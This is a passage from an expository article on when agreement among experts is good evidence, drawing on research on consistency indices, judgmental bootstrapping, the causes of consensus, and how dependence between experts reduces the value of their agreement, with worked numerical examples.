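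A simple model shows why counting how many experts agree can't expose such a mistake. Suppose scouts predict success for every player they think looks athletic and failure for the rest. Each scout reads a player's looks correctly 90% of the time, and their misreadings are independent. Two scouts agree when both read the player correctly or both misread him, which happens 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). A scout's prediction is right if the player's looks match his later success and the scout reads them correctly, or if the looks are misleading and the scout misreads them.

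| Looks match later success | Two scouts agree | One scout is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| for 50% of players | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| for 80% of players | 82% | 74% | 80% |

The scouts agree equally often in both rows. When looks are a valid cue, extra scouts help a little because the majority corrects individual misreadings, but no number of scouts raises accuracy above 80%. When looks are worthless as a cue, eleven scouts do no better than chance. Adding opinions brings the group closer to what the cue indicates, which is closer to the truth only if the cue is valid.

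A shared formula can have the same effect as a shared cue. Larrick and Feiler describe a formula that the financial industry widely adopted to estimate how closely the risks of different investments were linked. It left out the way mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell. Two analysts who applied it to the same portfolio would have got the same answer, and neither could have found the omission by checking with the other.

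Before counting how many experts agree, an outsider should therefore ask what they base their judgements on and how anyone found out that it works.

### When the outcome never arrives

The obvious objection is that people most need expert advice on questions whose outcomes come late or never. Someone deciding whether to act on a thirty-year forecast can't wait to see if it was right. A patient's recovery may be due to the treatment or to luck. For a prison sentence, it isn't clear what outcome would show that the judge chose correctly. If only a checked record counts, these experts' opinions count for nothing, which seems too harsh.

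*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* supports a reply to this view. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an opinion by the validity of the environment and by the expert's history of learning its rules. An outsider can investigate both before the outcome of the present case is known, and sometimes without any outcomes at all. For example, the argument that public information cannot predict share prices rests on how markets work. In other fields, researchers can study similar cases whose outcomes are known. If neither method finds any valid cues, the outsider still has reason to give the experts' agreement little weight.

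The record need not belong to the individual expert. As Larrick and Feiler point out, medical students learn treatments that others have tested in thousands of studies, so a doctor can prescribe well without personally discovering which drugs work. Such training also makes doctors agree, and here the agreement has a good basis. But schools pass on untested conventions in the same way, such as bloodletting, which doctors learned for centuries.

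This reply only partly removes the difficulty. Kahneman and Klein admit that an environment's validity is not always easy to determine. The result of Tetlock's study was not obvious when he began and became clear only about fifteen years later. Kahneman and Klein's test also can't supply the right answer. In 1940 it would have raised doubts about the count of 48 chromosomes, since the cells were hard to read and nobody had a confirmed count. It would have given only partial support to Tjio and Levan's count of 46 in 1956, because their slides offered much better cues but they had no confirmed count to check against either.

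Before asking experts for probabilities on any task, Wright and colleagues suggest checking whether the experts have had feedback, how long it took to arrive, whether their own actions affected the result, and whether there is an external standard to check them against. If the answers are unfavourable, they think only coherence can be secured, which means that the probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic. An expert who gives a 70% chance of war and a 50% chance of peace has certainly made a mistake. But coherence is a weak substitute for a record, because Wright and colleagues found no relationship between people's coherence and how well their probabilities matched events.

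## The view that an expert's own consistency matters more than agreement

We can check whether an expert's probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic without knowing outcomes. We can also give the expert the same case twice, some time apart, and compare the answers. Some researchers think this second check is a better indicator of expertise than agreement between experts. It suits judgements that have no known right answer, such as a student's grade or a prison sentence. For example, if a magistrate would jail an offender on Monday but release the same offender on Thursday, one of those decisions must be wrong.

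In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that agreement between experts is a necessary condition of expertise. He reasoned that if people with the same information reach different conclusions, they can't all be experts. David Weiss and James Shanteau replied in a 2004 article called "The vice of consensus and the virtue of consistency". Their criticism, as Weiss, Brennan and colleagues summarized it in *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009), was that people may agree on poor answers. Both sides thought a good judge should be self-consistent, so they differed only about whether experts must agree with each other.

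Some arithmetic supports Weiss and Shanteau's view. Because reliability limits validity, a doctor whose repeated ratings correlate at only 0.5 cannot reach a correlation above 0.71 with the patients' outcomes. If two doctors are each perfectly self-consistent but correlate at 0.5 with each other, one of them could still be right every time, or both could correlate with the outcomes at up to 0.87. They can reach these higher limits because their differences may come from each noticing something real that the other missed, whereas one doctor's inconsistency is only random scatter.

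Giving experts the same cases twice also helps to explain why they disagree. Suppose two doctors' judgments correlate at 0.5 with each other. If each doctor's first and second judgments also correlate at about 0.5, the doctors may be using the same method inconsistently. If each doctor's first and second judgments correlate at 0.95, the doctors are using different methods, and somebody needs to find out which is better.

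### How consistent experts are

A noise audit that includes some cases twice can measure how consistent each professional is, as well as how much professionals differ from one another. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a small study of this kind. Twenty-seven general practitioners read descriptions of 45 patients, based on real cases, and estimated each patient's probability of heart failure. Five of the patients appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same patient were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, 11 to 20 points apart 25% of the time, and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time. Some doctors were much more consistent than others.

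Consistency also differs between professions. Shanteau has reported that weather forecasters given the same information twice make almost identical predictions, with a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation for stockbrokers is about 0.40. That fits his earlier finding that forecasters perform well and stockbrokers perform badly. But forecasters also have better cues and faster feedback, so the comparison can't show that consistency makes them accurate.

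### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

A doctor who tells every patient that the risk is 50% is perfectly consistent and no use to anybody. Weiss and Shanteau therefore also look for *discrimination*, which means giving different judgements to different cases. Their *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index*, or CWS, combines the two:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical judgements, discrimination is the variance among the expert's average judgements for each case, multiplied by the number of times each case appears. Inconsistency is the variance among repeated judgements of the same case, averaged over all cases. Both are sample variances, with a denominator of one less than the number of values.

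Suppose four doctors each estimate the percentage risk for three patients, twice.

| Doctor | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |
| B | 10, 30 | 40, 60 | 70, 90 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 |
| C | 48, 50 | 49, 51 | 50, 52 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 78, 82 | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |

Doctor A's averages for the three patients are 20, 50 and 80. Their variance is 900, which is doubled to 1,800 because each patient appears twice. The two estimates for each patient are 2 points above and below their average, which gives a variance of 8. Dividing 1,800 by 8 gives a score of 225. Doctor B has the same averages but is much less consistent, and scores 9. Doctor C is the most consistent of the four but hardly distinguishes one patient from another, and scores 1, about what someone answering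 at random would score on a long test.

None of this uses the patients' true risks. If those risks were 20%, 50% and 80%, Doctor A would be an excellent judge and Doctor D a terrible one, even though their scores are the same.

### Testing the index against known answers

Weiss and colleagues tested CWS on two tasks with an answer key. In the first, 20 students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Each problem came up twice and stayed on the screen for three or five seconds. The researchers ranked the students by CWS and by accuracy, measured as the average distance from the correct answer. The rank correlation was 0.46.

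In the second, 12 experienced golfers putted a ball towards a taped cross from nine starting points. The researchers calculated CWS from the distance the ball rolled, without using the position of the cross. This time the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.68, so the index tracked skill fairly well without information about the right answers.

But the rival measure, agreement with the group, did better. Weiss and colleagues scored each golfer by how close the putts came to the group's average distance, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy. Closeness to the group's average also predicted accuracy well in the arithmetic task. They explain that the average answer is a good substitute for the correct one when people do a task reasonably well, which is close to the condition that Kurvers and colleagues set for their own method. The experiments therefore tested CWS where agreement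 was already informative. Its advocates recommend it mainly for fields where agreement might mislead, and these two tasks provide little evidence about how it performs there.

Other evidence comes from comparing groups or conditions that ought to differ in skill. In simulated air traffic control, CWS fell as the number of aircraft increased, and it kept rising with training after the number of accidents had stopped falling. Ergonomists, who study how work affects the body, scored higher than members of other professions when judging patients' risk of arm disorders. *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, reports less favourable results. Qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in weather scenarios, but their CWS scores did not differ significantly and were not related to flight experience. The index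 may have missed the pilots' expertise, or flying may not have made them better at this task. It is hard to tell which without an answer key for the scenarios.

Mellers and colleagues studied forecasters whose accuracy was already known. Thousands had entered forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency, and the organisers named the top 2% each year "superforecasters". In two surveys, superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful" in statements about world events. The researchers counted people as consistent if they gave a phrase similar numbers whatever the event, and as discriminating if they put a wide gap between "almost certain" and "almost impossible". The superforecasters did as well as the other groups or better on both measures.

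So accurate people tend to be consistent, at least on this task. It doesn't follow that consistent people tend to be accurate, which is what an outsider needs to know.

### Consistent use of an irrelevant cue

An expert can earn a high CWS by consistently judging on an irrelevant feature or by making the same error every time. Doctor D, for example, might be rating patients by age when age has nothing to do with the disease. Adding 15 points to all of Doctor A's estimates would leave that doctor's score at 225.

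*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a study in which 16 sales managers predicted which life insurance agents would succeed. The more experienced managers were no more accurate than the others, and Armstrong calls them consistent but inaccurate.

Weiss and colleagues accept the objection. They say that a high CWS always accompanies good performance but does not guarantee it. They recommend using knowledge of the field to choose a measure that captures the most important part of the task. In the air traffic studies, for example, researchers eventually settled on the time an aircraft took to pass through the controller's sector.

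This reply makes the index less attractive, because someone must now decide which measure captures the most important part of the task, and that person will usually be an expert in the same field. If everyone in the field trusts the same worthless cue, that expert will probably choose a measure that rewards it. Weiss and colleagues admit a similar circularity in validating the index, since an analyst has to assume who the real experts are before checking whether they score higher. They think this is unavoidable in early research.

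A low score is more useful than a high one, because an expert who cannot tell cases apart, or who judges the same case differently each time, is not doing the task well, whatever the right answers are. That holds only if the cases differ and the expert doesn't remember the first answer. Many tasks cannot be repeated this way.

### Replacing the expert with an equation

If inconsistency makes experts less accurate, removing it should make them more accurate, even when nobody knows the outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. They had to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using only scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, which had already diagnosed each as clearly one or the other. Each psychologist rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

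For each psychologist, Goldberg then found the equation that best reproduced that person's ratings:

predicted rating = a + b1 × score 1 + b2 × score 2 + … + b11 × score 11

The weights, b1 to b11, show how much each of the 11 scores seemed to count for that psychologist. The hospital diagnoses are not used to set them. The equation reproduces the psychologist's judgment, mistakes included, but unlike the psychologist it always gives the same rating to the same scores. Researchers call the method *judgmental bootstrapping* because it seems to let experts pull themselves up by their own bootstraps.

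Goldberg compared both sets of ratings with the diagnoses.

| Who or what rated the patients | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Most accurate equation | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Equation fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Typical equation | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

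When Goldberg fitted and tested the equations on the same patients, 86% of the equations were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Most still did better when he tested them on patients he had not used to fit them. The share was 79% when he fitted them on a seventh of the patients and 72% when he used a tenth. The typical gain was small, however, with accuracy rising from 0.28 to 0.31.

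### Where the gain comes from

A formula that Goldberg took from earlier research shows why the gain was small. It splits a psychologist's correlation with the diagnoses into two parts:

psychologist's correlation = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E is the correlation between the diagnoses and the predictions of the equation of this kind that best fits them. S is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the predictions of the equation that imitates them. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, so it shows how well the psychologist weighted the scores. C is the correlation between the two equations' errors. It is positive if the psychologist noticed meaningful patterns that a weighted sum cannot express.

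The imitating equation reproduces itself perfectly, so for the equation S is 1. The second part then disappears, leaving

equation's correlation = G × E

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05, for a total of 0.29. (The measured figure was 0.28, slightly different because the inputs are averages over 29 people.) For the equation, the figure is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The equation lost the 0.05 that came from the psychologist's ability to spot patterns, but gained 0.07 by applying the same weights every time.

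The best possible equation would have reached 0.46, 0.18 more than the typical psychologist. An equation that imitated the psychologist recovered 0.03 of that. The other 0.15 was lost because the psychologists weighted the scores badly, and an equation that copies their weights cannot correct them. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, an equation built from their judgements will contain it too.

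### Later studies

Armstrong collected 11 comparisons of experts with equations fitted to their own judgements, from fields such as education, marketing and finance. The equations were more accurate in eight comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. In one of the clearest cases, 98 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 110 people entering graduate school, and every student's equation was more accurate than the student. A later review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), pooled the results of many such studies and also found that the equations did better than the people. The advantage was larger when studies checked judgements against an objective outcome than when they used a subjective one or a test score.

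Other evidence suggests that an expert's exact weights matter little to the equations' accuracy. Armstrong cites a reanalysis of four studies, including Goldberg's, in which equations that gave every cue equal weight did better than equations fitted to the experts. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found that randomly chosen weights, applied consistently, predicted better than the experts did in three sets of hiring data covering 847 people. Armstrong concludes that the important steps are to choose the right cues, to know whether each one counts for or against, and to get the weights roughly right. An expert may be very useful for choosing the cues but less useful for combining them case by case.

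An equation also leaves out anything that isn't on its list of cues. Someone at a racecourse can see that a horse has a broken leg, but an equation based on past races would still predict a win. Armstrong knew of no study in which this had been a serious problem.

### When consistency makes matters worse

Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts in the United States rated 500 ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed. An equation fitted to a typical judge's ratings matched them closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The judges gave too much weight to the length of the ear. The equation could not correct this, but it made the mistake visible, because anyone could compare its weights with the factors that affected the harvest.

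The equations did worse in only one comparison, in which 116 interviewers in the Israeli army predicted how well 26,197 conscripts would do. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with later disciplinary records, compared with 0.216 for their equations. The interviewers had favoured independent-minded conscripts, although there was no reason to expect independence to keep soldiers out of trouble, and Armstrong points out that the equation applied this wrong rule consistently.

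When experts estimate a quantity, removing noise always lowers the mean squared error, but it can make a yes-or-no decision less likely to be correct. Armstrong notes that reviewers for academic journals tend to be biased against surprising findings, and suggests that researchers with such findings should hope the reviewers are unreliable. Suppose a paper deserves to be published, but biased reviewers rate it on average 10 points below the journal's threshold. If they are perfectly consistent, the journal will reject it every time. If their ratings scatter around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the paper has about a 16% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted. The same scatter would also lead the journal to accept some bad papers.

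### Choosing an expert without knowing the outcomes

Goldberg also asked whether someone who did not know the diagnoses could have identified the best psychologists. How closely a psychologist's ratings followed an equation was unrelated to accuracy. This measure reflects more than self-consistency, since it also penalises people who respond to complicated patterns, but the finding still counts against choosing an expert for being consistent.

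Agreement with the others was a safer guide, because a hospital that chose a psychologist close to the group's average would have avoided the worst judges, though it would also have missed the best. Equations based on psychologists close to the average did about as well as the average itself, while those based on psychologists far from it did either much better or much worse.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than making a typical psychologist consistent, with a correlation of 0.35 against 0.31. Averaging removes most of each person's noise, and fitting an equation to the average brought no further gain. Averaging should also cancel weighting mistakes that differ between people. If the psychologists' departures from the best weights had been independent, averaging would have raised G from 0.68 to about 0.98. G rose only to 0.72, so most of the psychologists were weighting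 the scores wrongly in much the same way.

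## The view that it depends on why the experts agree

A hospital that saw only the matching ratings of Goldberg's psychologists could not have known how much of their agreement came from their shared mistake. Some philosophers conclude that outsiders should ask what caused an agreement before they treat it as evidence. On this view, agreement supports a claim if good evidence convinced the experts, but not if a common funder, a common method or fear of punishment would have made them agree anyway.

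Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that a consensus is probably based on knowledge when knowledge explains it better than anything else does. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *inference to the best explanation*. Miller illustrates it with someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds chewed cheese in the cupboard, sees a hole underneath and concludes that there is a mouse.

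One alternative explanation is luck. A person who reads the time from a stopped watch may happen to be right but doesn't know the time. Another, which Miller calls *epistemic misfortune*, is that something systematically misleads the experts, such as unrepresentative evidence or a shared prejudice. Experts may also publicly agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences and hid major disagreements about what doses were safe. They worried that physicists would claim the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

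### Tucker's requirements

Miller starts from a 2003 account by the philosopher Aviezer Tucker. Tucker held that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus if the experts are uncoerced, varied, and numerous enough.

Soviet scientists risked the Gulag if they did not support Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation. Their support would have been the same whether the theory was true or false, so it was no evidence for it.

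Tucker's main requirement is variety, meaning that the experts do not all share an interest, ideology, bias or power relationship that could explain why they agree. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment. If the people in a test group share only the treatment, the treatment probably caused any effect they show. Similarly, if experts share only knowledge of their subject, that knowledge probably caused their agreement. The group must also be large, because a few very different people can easily agree by coincidence.

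Another philosopher, Miriam Solomon, had argued in her 2001 book *Social Empiricism* that large groups can agree by coincidence too. In her historical cases, a theory won general acceptance because different people favoured it for different reasons, many of them unrelated to the evidence. Tucker thought this very unlikely, because the chances multiply. If ten groups have ten separate biases, and each bias has a 70% chance of leading its group to a given theory, all ten will settle on it only about 3% of the time.

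Miller replies that this calculation concerns complete agreement, which is rare even when nearly everyone is convinced. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it 99% of the time. Tucker counted only complete agreement as a consensus. By that definition, there is no consensus that HIV causes AIDS, because a few scientists deny it. Yet the claim guides research, treatment and prevention.

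Miller also thinks that separate biases often favor the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. The main cause is a bacterium. An influential 1954 paper by Palmer seemed to refute the bacterial theory, and Palmer had much higher standing than the theory's supporters. According to accepted physiology, bacteria could not survive in such an acidic stomach. Drug companies held patents on antacids that patients took continually, so they had little to gain from a disease that one course of antibiotics could cure. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics to try to change his colleagues' minds. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

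### Miller's three conditions

Miller replaces Tucker's requirements with three of his own. The more fully a consensus meets each one, the more likely it is to rest on knowledge.

The experts must share standards of evidence, a formal language and a basic picture of what they are studying. Miller calls this *social calibration*, and it rules out agreement that exists only in words. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document that left terms such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights" open to different readings, so the countries may not have agreed on much. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality still meet the condition, because they all use the same mathematics. But Miller would limit their consensus to the theory's observable content, which they all accept.

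Different lines of evidence must also seem to support the claim, and the experts must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. This condition, *apparent consilience of evidence*, rules out agreement that is only a by-product of one technique. A pattern that shows up under several kinds of microscope is probably in the sample, not the instrument. Tucker's varied groups often use different kinds of evidence, but Miller points out that they may all rely on the same kind. He requires only that the evidence appear to converge, because scientists have no single accepted way of weighing, say, animal experiments against surveys of patients.

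The third condition, *social diversity*, rules out a common interest or outlook that shaped the evidence itself. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population surveys and chemical studies of smoke both support it, and they don't seem to share any doubtful assumption. But tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all the studies. The evidence still seems to converge, but the companies' money now explains this better than knowledge does.

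There is some evidence that funding affects what studies conclude. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. Part of the gap may exist because companies chose more promising drugs to study. Still, a gap that large is a good reason to check who funded the studies before counting how many agree.

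Diversity also protects against influences that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a drug trial. One anthropologist has argued that biologists overlooked the egg's active part in fertilisation because they pictured it as a sleeping beauty. Critics might object that science produced many good theories while excluding most women and most of the world's people. Miller answers that those communities were less diverse but not completely uniform, and that some of their theories may have been less grounded in knowledge than people thought.

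### Applying the conditions

The claim that human activity is partly responsible for recent global warming meets the conditions well. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* cites a study in which 97.1% of the climate science abstracts that took a position endorsed it. Climate scientists share the physics and measurement methods that the claim requires, though they do not agree on exactly how much warming will follow. The evidence comes from several sources. Laboratory measurements show that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and thermometers show that the surface has warmed. Satellites and weather balloons show the upper atmosphere cooling while the lower atmosphere warms, which greenhouse gases would cause and a brighter sun would not. Diversity is probably the weakest point, since most of the researchers are from rich countries. But climate scientists also work in countries that export oil, and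 it is hard to name an interest they all share that could have produced all these measurements.

The consensus that acid caused ulcers meets the first condition, because medical scientists understood the claim in the same way. It does badly on the second, because the case against bacteria rested largely on one paper and the field paid little attention to people who kept proposing a bacterial cause. It also does badly on the third, because companies selling the treatment had a stake in the answer. Much of this is easier to see now than it was in 1970, when the physiology, Palmer's paper and the standard treatment all seemed to fit together.

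The mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes would have been easier to doubt. The cytologists had no obvious stake in the number, but an outsider could have noticed that they all relied on the same kind of evidence.

### Whether followers add anything

Miller's conditions apply to whole communities. Philosophers have also argued about a simpler case, in which one expert accepts a claim because another does. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence that the guru is right, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when more people repeat it uncritically.

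He supports this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that expert X accepts a claim and expert Y then accepts it too. Y's opinion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is true) / P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y accepts X's claim whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the figure is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to go along with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

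The table shows what this means if X is right 70% of the time and the claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand.

| How Y decides | Y agrees when X is right | Y agrees when X is wrong | Claim is true if both accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Copies X at random, 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Checks X's reasons and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 78% |
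| Judges independently and is right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 84% |

Y's agreement can therefore add evidence for a claim Y learned from X, as long as Y looks for flaws in X's reasons and would have rejected the claim if Y had found one.

Dependence between experts' opinions matters only if it remains once the truth is fixed. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett defines two experts' opinions as completely independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other, whether we suppose the claim is true or suppose it is false. How often the experts agree is a poor guide to whether their opinions are independent in this sense. Two experts who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met, because both are usually right.

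Opinions can also be dependent when nobody copies anyone else. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, one from how it moves its head and one from how it struts. Each is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. If one person using the first method says "female" and millions using the second say "male", the two answers are equally likely to be right, because the millions were certain to agree with one another. Experts who learned the same technique can be dependent like this even if they work on different continents. But experts with complementary strengths may rarely make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among independent experts.

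Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's reason for thinking so, which is that dependent opinions add nothing. He argues that this principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumours are unconvincing.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. According to Barnett, she argued that nobody has found a kind of dependence that makes an opinion worthless among people who are equally rational and well informed. If a student in a logic exam copies a classmate's answer after checking it, or at least after considering whether the classmate is good at logic, the student's agreement is some evidence for the answer. A student who would copy anybody is irrational, and Lackey thought this was enough to explain why that student's opinion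 is worthless.

Barnett replies that the chicken experts are all rational and reliable, yet the agreement of millions of them counts for no more than one expert's opinion. He also shows that Lackey's other cases fit a probabilistic definition. When a student copies a classmate's answer, this gives an outsider new evidence by revealing that the student thinks the classmate is good at logic, unless the outsider already knew that. Goldman's ratio handles the cases Lackey describes, since a follower who checks anything relevant is more likely to agree when the claim is true. The word "follower" covers both people who check and people who don't, and only those who don't check add nothing.

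Goldman thinks a novice can expect experts in most scientific fields to be at least partly independent, because they have reason to criticise one another. Near-complete agreement may therefore deserve extra weight. When a field is more evenly split, he thinks the larger side is not automatically more credible, because the experts on the smaller side may be more reliable or less dependent on one another.

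### Experts who judge for themselves

If deference makes agreement less informative, outsiders benefit when experts form their own opinions. Dellsén argues for this in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020). He calls experts autonomous to the extent that other people's opinions on a question do not directly influence their own. Autonomous experts may still use one another's data and change their minds because of one another's arguments.

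Dellsén grants that experts should take the opinions of equally able colleagues into account when deciding what to believe, but what they say as experts can differ from what they believe. For example, a doctor who gives a second opinion may set the first doctor's diagnosis aside and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest. The patient learns more from that than from a verdict that already factors in the first diagnosis.

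Dellsén measures a group's dependence as

dependence = P(all members accept the claim) / product of each member's probability of accepting it

He compares two groups that are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true, and whose individual members are equally likely to accept it. He proves that the claim is more probable when the agreement comes from the group whose members depend less on one another. This result follows largely from his assumptions, because if both groups agree equally often on true claims and one group agrees more often overall, its extra agreements must all be on false claims.

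In practice, experts who defer to one another often agree more on true claims as well. Dellsén shows that the result still holds if the difference in dependence is large enough. In the earlier example, three independent experts were each right 70% of the time, and a claim they all accepted was 93% likely to be true. If two of them always copied the third, all three would agree on true claims about twice as often, but a claim they all accepted would be only 70% likely to be true.

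However, the independent experts unanimously accept a claim less than a fifth of the time, while the copiers do so half the time. Dellsén acknowledges that autonomy may leave a field with fewer agreed findings, or make it slower to reach them, and that sometimes this will matter more.

### When some dissent is reassuring

Complete agreement can be a sign that experts have stopped judging for themselves. In the early twentieth century, the renowned French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a form of radiation called N-rays. Several other French physicists then reported seeing them, and the theory became widely accepted in France, but N-rays do not exist. Psychologists have found that the pressure to conform is strongest when everybody else agrees and falls sharply once anyone dissents.

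Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a consensus with a few dissenters is often better evidence for a layperson than unanimity. In his example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. The layperson thinks there is a 1% chance of *groupthink*, meaning that virtually all the others adopted the majority's opinion. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts decides independently, with a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false.

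Without groupthink, exactly 44 of the 49 will accept a true theory about 18% of the time, but all 49 will do so only 0.6% of the time. Complete agreement is much more likely with groupthink. So if all 100 experts agree, groupthink becomes a serious possibility despite its low starting probability, and the last 49 opinions lose much of their value as evidence. In Dellsén's example, the theory gets the most support when 95 experts accept it. Unanimity still supports it, but only about as much as a majority of 86 does.

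This depends on how reliable the layperson thinks the experts are. If each of the 49 had a 99.9% chance of accepting a true theory, all of them would accept it 95% of the time, and unanimity would not be suspicious. So Dellsén leaves out well-established facts, such as that bacteria cause tuberculosis.

He thinks the 97% agreement on climate change is probably stronger evidence than 100% would be. He adds that people who publicise the few dissenting scientists are unintentionally giving laypeople a reason to trust the rest. That follows only if the dissent shows that experts felt free to disagree. Industry-funded dissent might exist even if all the other experts were following the majority.

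### Whether outsiders can check

Outsiders often cannot see why experts agree. The geneticists of 1956 hid their disagreements from the public. The team that kept finding 46 chromosomes in liver cells stopped its study, so people outside the field had little chance of hearing about the contrary counts. Goldman considers a bias that affects a whole field more serious than one expert's financial interest, partly because novices find it much harder to detect. The reasons for agreement may remain unclear even in hindsight. Miller blames status and commercial interests for part of the mistake about ulcers, but other philosophers have explained it without mentioning either.

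The view is also easy to abuse. *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a research proposal by philosophers, describes a growing number of people, including climate deniers and opponents of vaccines, who dismiss scientific consensus by groundlessly blaming it on conspiracies or social pressure. Every consensus has a social history, so a determined critic can always find a funder or an intellectual trend to blame.

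But a possible bias is the best explanation only if it accounts for the agreement that actually exists, and it usually has other effects that people can look for. If coercion explains a consensus, experts whom the coercer can't punish should be freer to disagree. If money explains it, studies with other funders should reach different results, as the cancer drug studies did. If a poor technique explains it, a better one should give a different answer, as happened with the number of human chromosomes in 1956. Someone who says that research grants explain the consensus on global warming still has to explain the thermometer and satellite readings.

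The research proposal also suggests a definition of independence that outsiders may find easier to use. Experts are independent to the extent that they are not open to the same doubts. An outsider can list the reasons for doubting one expert and ask which of them also apply to the others. Every reason to doubt a guru applies equally to the guru's followers, but two laboratories with different methods and funders share far fewer reasons for doubt.

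These checks don't remove the difficulty entirely. Miller accepts that what counts as a good explanation depends on background knowledge, and outsiders get much of theirs from other experts. People who distrust universities will find bias a plausible explanation for almost any academic consensus, and the view offers no neutral way to settle their dispute with people who trust universities.

Still, showing that bias produced a consensus does not show that the consensus is false. Miller stresses that when a consensus does not rest on knowledge, the claim may still be true and the experts may still have good reasons for it. Outsiders lose only the extra reason that the agreement would have given them to believe it. In 1970, proof that drug companies had encouraged the acid theory would have been a reason to trust the consensus less, but it would not have shown that bacteria caused ulcers.

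## How much one more agreeing expert adds

An outsider who finds that several experts are open to the same doubts must still decide how far to discount their agreement. Experts who copy others without checking add nothing, but most fall somewhere between copying and full independence. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calculates how many independent sources a panel of dependent ones is worth, and finds that the number is often remarkably low.

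### The equivalent number of independent experts

Suppose that J experts estimate a long series of quantities. Their errors average zero over the series, each expert has the same mean squared error, m, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The panel's average estimate then has a mean squared error of

m × (1 + (J − 1)r) / J

For n independent experts r is zero, and the mean squared error of their average is m / n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

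n = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

If r is 0.6, thirteen experts are worth 13 / 8.2, or about 1.6, independent ones. As J grows, n approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of experts is worth more than about 1.7 independent ones.

| Error correlation | 2 experts are worth | 10 experts | 100 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
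| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

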